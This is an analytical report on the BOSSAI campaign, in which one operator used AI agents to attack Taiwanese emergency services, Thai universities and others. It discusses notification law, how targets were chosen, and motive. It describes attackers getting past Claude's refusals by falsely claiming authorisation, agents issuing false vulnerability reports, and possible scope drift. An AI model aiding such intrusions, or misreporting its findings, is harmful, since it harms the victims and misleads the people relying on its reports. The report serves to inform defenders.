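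The 72-hour limit starts when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, not when the data is stolen. A university that learned of its breach on 4 November would normally have had until 7 November to report it, or 19 November at the latest. For a university that has read about BOSSAI in the news but found no sign of an intrusion, the 72 hours may not have started. Reports to the regulator aren't normally public, so the universities' silence doesn't show that they have broken the law.

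### When Taiwanese law requires notification

Taiwan's Personal Data Protection Act has long required an organisation to notify people after a leak, but only if the leak results from the organisation's own violation of the act. The lender would probably meet that condition, because the act requires reasonable security and the researchers confirmed 16 injection points in its system. The act also lets an organisation establish the facts before notifying people, and it sets no fixed deadline. Separate industry rules require companies to report serious leaks to their regulator, commonly within 72 hours, but which rules apply to the lender depends on its licence.

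In late 2025 Taiwan's legislature amended the act to require notification even when the organisation was not at fault, and to add a general duty to report larger incidents to the authorities. The legislature left the starting date to the cabinet, so the lender's exact duties depend on whether the new provisions were in force when it learned of the theft.

Government agencies have a much shorter deadline for reporting to other officials, because rules under the Cyber Security Management Act give them one hour after they learn of an incident. Those reports aren't public either, so the fire agency and the fire departments may have reported promptly without the people in the records being told.

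None of the Thai or Taiwanese organisations appears to have announced that it has notified the people affected. Some may have notified them privately, although a message to thousands of students or borrowers would be hard to keep out of the news.

Taiwan's data-protection law covers only living people. If a cardiac-arrest patient died, the law may not require anyone to tell the family that a hacker sold the details of the emergency call. Even full compliance might therefore leave out the people the alleged scheme harmed most, the relatives whom the undertaker came to see.

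## How the targets were chosen

The operator seems to have chosen the campaign's countries and sectors himself. How he picked organisations within them is clear only for Thailand, where he started from a search and ranked the results. The agents had more influence over which findings to pursue, partly because he had told them not to bother him.

### Countries and sectors

According to The Hacker News, the operator "aimed the agents" at organisations in at least eleven countries. No published account describes an agent picking a country unprompted, but none reproduces his instructions, so he may have accepted a model's suggestions.

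The operator probably chose a kind of target for each country. In the known cases, the agents targeted emergency services and financial firms in Taiwan and universities in Thailand, while in Mexico the operator mostly collected household phone records. If he had told the agents to look for weak systems anywhere, they would presumably have found some Taiwanese universities and Thai lenders too. However, the press may have reported only the most striking cases from each country.

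Taiwan, where the operator lived, received by far the most attention. He would have known its institutions and could easily have checked what the agents brought back. But it was also the riskiest place for him to attack, because Taiwanese police, unlike Mexican police, can search a home in Hualien. Criminals who worry about arrest often avoid victims in their own country. Many Russian-speaking ransomware groups, for example, avoid Russian organisations. The operator may have been careless, or something in Taiwan may have been worth the risk.

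No account explains why he chose Thailand or Mexico.

### The list of Thai universities

The accounts describe a selection method only for the Thai universities. The operator used what Lagonsin calls "infrastructure search tools" to find hundreds of possible targets, then prioritized those most likely to be vulnerable.

The companies behind such tools connect to addresses across the internet and record the responses. An entry in their catalogue may include the type of software, its version, the title of a web page and the name of the organisation that runs it. A user can search by country or organisation and get a list of matching entries within seconds. Security teams use the same services to find machines their own organisations have forgotten.

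The search produced the 489 candidates at 45 institutions. Lagonsin attributes the ranking to the operator, but the operator could have given the job to an agent, and the accounts don't describe the criteria. A catalogue entry contains some clues about a site's security, such as an old software version or an administrator's login page that anyone can open. It can't show whether a particular form is open to SQL injection, though an old site is more likely to have one that is.

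Even a crude ranking can save a lot of work, which is why an attacker with limited time would rank the list first. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of the 489 systems had a usable flaw and the operator had time to try 50 of them. If he picked at random from the whole list, he would find about five of the flawed ones. If flaws were four times as common among his top 50 as in the whole list, he would find about 20.

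The operator would not learn from the ranking what data those systems held. A thief who wanted students' identity numbers would start with the registrar's system, however well the university protected it. This operator's method instead favoured small colleges with neglected websites over famous universities with good IT departments.

It may even have steered him away from valuable data, because universities tend to look after their most important systems best and may neglect others, such as the website of a conference held ten years ago. But a neglected site sometimes shares a database with an important one, so an attacker can still reach valuable data through it. The accounts don't identify the systems the agents broke into, so the administrator table and the student information could have come from either a neglected system or an important one.

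Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes attackers, whom the security company calls SHADOW-AETHER-040, who worked in the opposite order. They first chose organisations in Latin America, mainly government bodies, and then used Shodan, a similar search service, to find which of those organisations' systems were reachable from the internet. Their method suits an attacker who wants a particular organisation's data, while the one BOSSAI used in Thailand suits an attacker who will take whatever data he can get.

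### Emergency services in Taiwan

The targets in Taiwan's emergency services appear to have been chosen for their field of work. They include a dispatch system, a supplier of dispatch technology, the national fire agency, the disaster-response centre and fire departments in five cities. They don't share an obvious weakness, and at several of them the agents found nothing they could use.

Few people outside the fire service would have heard of the supplier. It could have turned up in a general search for exposed database panels, but the operator or an agent seems more likely to have been looking for anything connected with dispatching. A model asked to list organisations involved in Taiwan's emergency response could have produced most of these names, though the published accounts don't describe such a request.

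If this reading is right, the operator used at least two methods. For at least the emergency services in Taiwan, he decided what kind of system he wanted and then looked for a way in. In Thailand, he looked for easy ways in and took whatever they led to.

### Which findings to pursue

Within a task, an agent could decide what to try next. When the work needed a second agent, the operator chose which report to pass on. A real weakness could go unused because an agent dismissed it or the operator never acted on it.

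The accounts don't describe how he decided which reports to spend time on. The agents' severity ratings would have been a poor guide, because many of the serious weaknesses they reported didn't exist. Pursuing these false reports left him less time for real weaknesses, so some organisations may have escaped as a result.

In a separate campaign in July 2026, hackers who attacked Taiwanese government agencies automated more of this work. According to the security company Dream, cited by Paganini in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, the hackers' tool continuously re-ranked possible attack paths as evidence came in. When a path failed, the tool sent another agent to search the internet and devise a new approach. In BOSSAI, the only known ranking took place before the attacks, when the operator sorted a list of candidates. After that, it was up to him to adjust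 the plan across agents.

### The Honduran military system

In a lawful penetration test, the scope is the systems that the client has authorised the tester to attack. Testers take scope seriously because a client can't give permission to attack somebody else's computers. BOSSAI had no client, so an agent's scope depended on the operator's request and how the agent interpreted it.

During a search related to Mexico, an agent found a Honduran military host (a computer connected to a network). Lagonsin reports that the agent judged the host to be outside its scope and dropped it. The simplest explanation is that the task concerned Mexico, not Honduras. Such a search can easily return hosts in other countries, since location records for internet addresses are often wrong and Spanish search terms match pages across Latin America.

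The agent may also have been avoiding military systems, or following a rule in one of the penetration-testing platforms, whose makers have good reason to restrict users to a list of authorised targets. The press accounts don't quote the agent's explanation.

Acronis describes the target as a military base and counts it among the "potential lucrative targets" that the agents passed over. It is hard to judge how much the operator lost as a result, because a military host could be a way into an internal network or just the server for a public website, and none of the accounts describes a weakness in this one. Acronis lists military systems among the campaign's targets, but this is the only one that the press accounts describe, so there is no publicly described attack on a military system.

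Acronis blames the missed targets on the operator giving his agents too much autonomy. A human assistant who found something valuable just outside an assignment would probably ask whether to continue. The agents had instructions not to ask, so this one had to guess what the operator wanted. Its decision stood unless he later found it in the records. He was already struggling with the volume of output, so he may never have learned that the host existed.

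An autonomous agent could also attack organisations its operator had never considered. Acronis warns of scope drift, in which an agent strays from its original task. The accounts don't attribute any BOSSAI victim to scope drift, but because it is possible, an organisation's presence among the targets doesn't prove that the operator wanted to attack it.

The agent may have dropped the Honduran host because of its location, in which case a task covering Central America would have put the same host in scope. The case therefore doesn't show that agents avoid sensitive targets.

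The attackers in Trend Micro's case supervised their agent more closely and interrupted it when it went in the wrong direction, so its misunderstandings were less likely to make them miss something. But supervision takes time, and the BOSSAI operator was trying to cover hundreds of organisations by himself.

### Money from any target he could find

Acronis could not identify any goal beyond compromising as many organisations as possible, "presumably to monetize the activity". Lagonsin also reports that the researchers found no clear political or ideological motive and thought financial gain most likely. The financial motive is an inference, because the published accounts of Acronis's research don't describe a ransom demand, an advertisement for stolen data or a payment to the operator.

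The range of targets supports a financial motive. Online shops, gambling sites, banks and lenders all handle money or hold information useful for fraud. The Thai universities fit too, because the operator ranked them by how easy they looked to attack. Student records may not be worth much, but they took him little effort to get.

The Mexican phone records support the view that the operator wanted money, but not that the attacks were indiscriminate. Compiling a directory doesn't compromise an organisation, and the operator made a point of covering affluent neighbourhoods.

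An indiscriminate attacker also needs a way to make money from whatever he finds. Cisco Talos, which examined an exposed server belonging to the criminal group UAT-10147, reports that the group used hijacked web servers for search fraud, which manipulates search engines to bring traffic to pages the criminals choose. Almost any working website is useful for that, whether it belongs to a university or a games company, so the group had little reason to be selective. The data the BOSSAI operator collected would have needed different buyers, because a fraudster who wants to target wealthy Mexican households has no obvious use for the accounts of a Thai university's website administrators.

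Indiscriminate crime doesn't explain well why the attacks concentrated on Taiwan's emergency services. Fire departments don't hold customers' money, and attacking them is likely to draw police attention. An attacker who only wanted easy profits would have had better targets in the ten other countries.

### A buyer for ambulance calls

According to 張, investigators allege that undertakers were buying such data, and a known buyer would explain that concentration. Undertakers would want the times and street-level locations in the Taipei dispatch records. A buyer would also explain the interest in several fire departments and in a company that supplied dispatch technology, since any of them might lead to records of calls from another area.

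It would also explain why the operator was willing to attack organisations at home, because a Taiwanese undertaker can't use ambulance call data from Thailand, even if it is easy to steal.

Some of the emergency targets would have been less useful to undertakers. The Taipei patient platform held data from 2018, which is too old to help an undertaker find business now. The agents may have found it while searching for current calls. The disaster-response centre is also an odd choice, because undertakers need to hear about individual deaths and such a centre presumably deals with larger emergencies. An agent told to look at emergency services might still have included it without considering what a buyer would pay for.

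The theft that Acronis confirmed concerns Taipei, while the published criminal case concerns the national fire agency and Taoyuan. No public evidence shows that anyone bought the Taipei records. The known-buyer explanation therefore assumes that both were part of the same business, which is plausible but unproven.

A funeral business does not explain why the operator targeted the universities, the lender or the Mexican directory. He might have had other customers, but nobody has described any. He may also have started with one profitable kind of data and then used the same agents to look for others. That would explain why the emergency targets look carefully chosen and many of the rest look opportunistic.

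### Espionage

Acronis describes the goal as "persistent espionage campaigns", and The Hacker News files its article under cyber espionage. Some of the targets, such as military systems, would interest a foreign intelligence service. Information about how Taiwan dispatches fire crews and responds to disasters could help an enemy plan an attack, and compromising a supplier could give attackers access to several public bodies.

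A spy would have little reason to attack gambling sites or compile a directory of wealthy Mexican homes. The lender's accounts could conceivably help someone find officials with money problems, but fraud is a much simpler explanation. Acronis also found no clear affiliation. "Espionage" may be used loosely to mean secretly collecting data, in which case it describes what the agents did but gives little indication of who wanted the results.

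An agent decided to abandon the Honduran host, apparently without consulting the operator, so the decision isn't evidence for or against espionage as his motive.

The July campaign against Taiwan's government is a better candidate. The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days* reports that the hackers stole personnel records from the justice ministry and looked for weaknesses at a nuclear-safety agency. Officials did not name a group. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, experts suspect the hackers were from China, but neither Taiwan nor Dream would confirm this.

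The two campaigns are easy to confuse because of similar record counts. ChinaTechNews.com reports 2,500 stolen personnel records in July, and Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports more than 2,564. The administrator table that BOSSAI's agents took from a Thai university had 2,563 rows. The similar totals are the only connection between the two sets of records.

Money is the best-supported motive overall, and a buyer for emergency calls could plausibly explain the focus on Taiwan. The evidence for espionage is weak. The operator, who had spent months building twelve agents, might also have wanted to see what they could do, and some of the targets may have been experiments. Because the motive is uncertain, the universities and the lender can't infer from it who might use their data.

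### Did AI extend the operator's reach?

Lagonsin quotes Acronis's main conclusion that AI needn't make an attacker more sophisticated but can give one person "significantly greater reach and operational capacity". Reach could mean how many organisations the operator could examine, attack or break into, and the evidence is different for each.

The attacker was able to examine many organisations, but the hundreds of targets are weak evidence that AI made this possible, because long lists of targets are easy to compile. UAT-10147 had a list of about 170,000 web addresses, which it split into 17 files of about 10,000 each to scan them more efficiently. Neither splitting a text file nor searching a catalogue of internet-connected systems requires AI.

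If the estimate of about 25 is right, the number of organisations attacked is surprisingly small, and a patient criminal with ordinary tools could have attacked as many. The scanned or queued targets in at least eight other countries suggest that the operator meant to attack many more, but they don't show that he could have, since one person would still have had to read the results.

The variety of the findings is better evidence for Acronis's claim. Besides the SQL injection flaws, they included an encryption key in a website's code and a payment service that accepted wrong security codes. Finding such flaws usually requires understanding how a particular system works. One person can do this by hand, but doing it for a fire system one day and a payment service the next takes time and a range of skills. If the agents found these flaws with little help, they extended what he could investigate,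 but the accounts don't make clear how much he contributed.

Only about ten organisations had systems accessed or data collected, and the operator mostly used old methods against them. The campaign alone is therefore modest evidence that AI lets one attacker compromise more targets.

A separate case from October 2026 is stronger evidence. *Con 5,000 dólares y la IA* (Fuentes, 2026) describes an attacker who gave AI agents short instructions and tried to break into 1,200 websites. More than 100 attempts succeeded, or at least one in twelve, at a cost of about $50 per success. BOSSAI's success rate was higher, at about ten in 25, counting only the organisations that its agents attacked. But Fuentes's attacker broke into at least ten times as many targets, which matters more for a claim about reach.

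Trend Micro's case shows what more selective attackers could do with AI. SHADOW-AETHER-040 compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The dates and methods suggest this was part of the campaign in which a small group broke into nine Mexican agencies by mid-February.

| Campaign | Targets | Known successes |
|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI | Hundreds of organisations, of which the agents attacked about 25 | Access or data collection at about ten |
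| Attacker described by Fuentes | 1,200 websites | More than 100 |
| UAT-10147 | List of about 170,000 web addresses | Servers in five countries, with no overall total |
| SHADOW-AETHER-040 | Chosen organisations, mainly government bodies, number not published | Six Mexican government bodies in nine days |

The counts aren't directly comparable, because a website is a smaller target than a ministry and the 170,000 addresses may include several for the same organisation. Talos found affected servers in Brazil, Bolivia, China, Canada and Vietnam, but in its account of the list it doesn't say how many of the addresses led to a break-in. The group's only known success rate, from a separate count of one attack, was less than one in 500.

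The successes also differ in how much access the attackers gained. In the Mexican government cases, the attackers' agent could move from one server to others inside the victim's network, and in some cases the attackers stole the data they were after. BOSSAI's agents generally took what they could reach from the internet. They tried to get further at the dispatch supplier by installing a web shell, but failed. Attackers could therefore gain less access from ten organisations with one exposed database each than from a single compromised ministry.

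SHADOW-AETHER-040 also had a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude, and told it that the attacks were an authorised security exercise. According to Trend Micro, Claude frequently refused when a request identified the target as a government body, but the attackers got past the refusals after repeated attempts. This suggests that commercial models might have complied if the BOSSAI operator had lied about having permission, but it doesn't show that the lie would have worked on the models he used months later, several of which asked for proof.

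The BOSSAI operator's attacks ran on weaker models, so the campaign may understate what one person could do with better ones. The attacker's skill probably matters too. In a wider study of how attackers use AI, Cisco Talos found that AI was a "true force multiplier" for sophisticated attackers, while others got substandard results. The BOSSAI operator's skill is hard to judge, because he could build a complicated system of agents but couldn't get reliable reports from it.

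Better models wouldn't remove every limit on these attacks. Trend Micro saw attackers fail, even with an AI agent's help, because the agent couldn't find a way deeper into a well-configured network. It concludes that agents "cannot conjure vulnerabilities". Much of BOSSAI's success depended on mistakes the victims could have corrected, such as leaving a default password unchanged.
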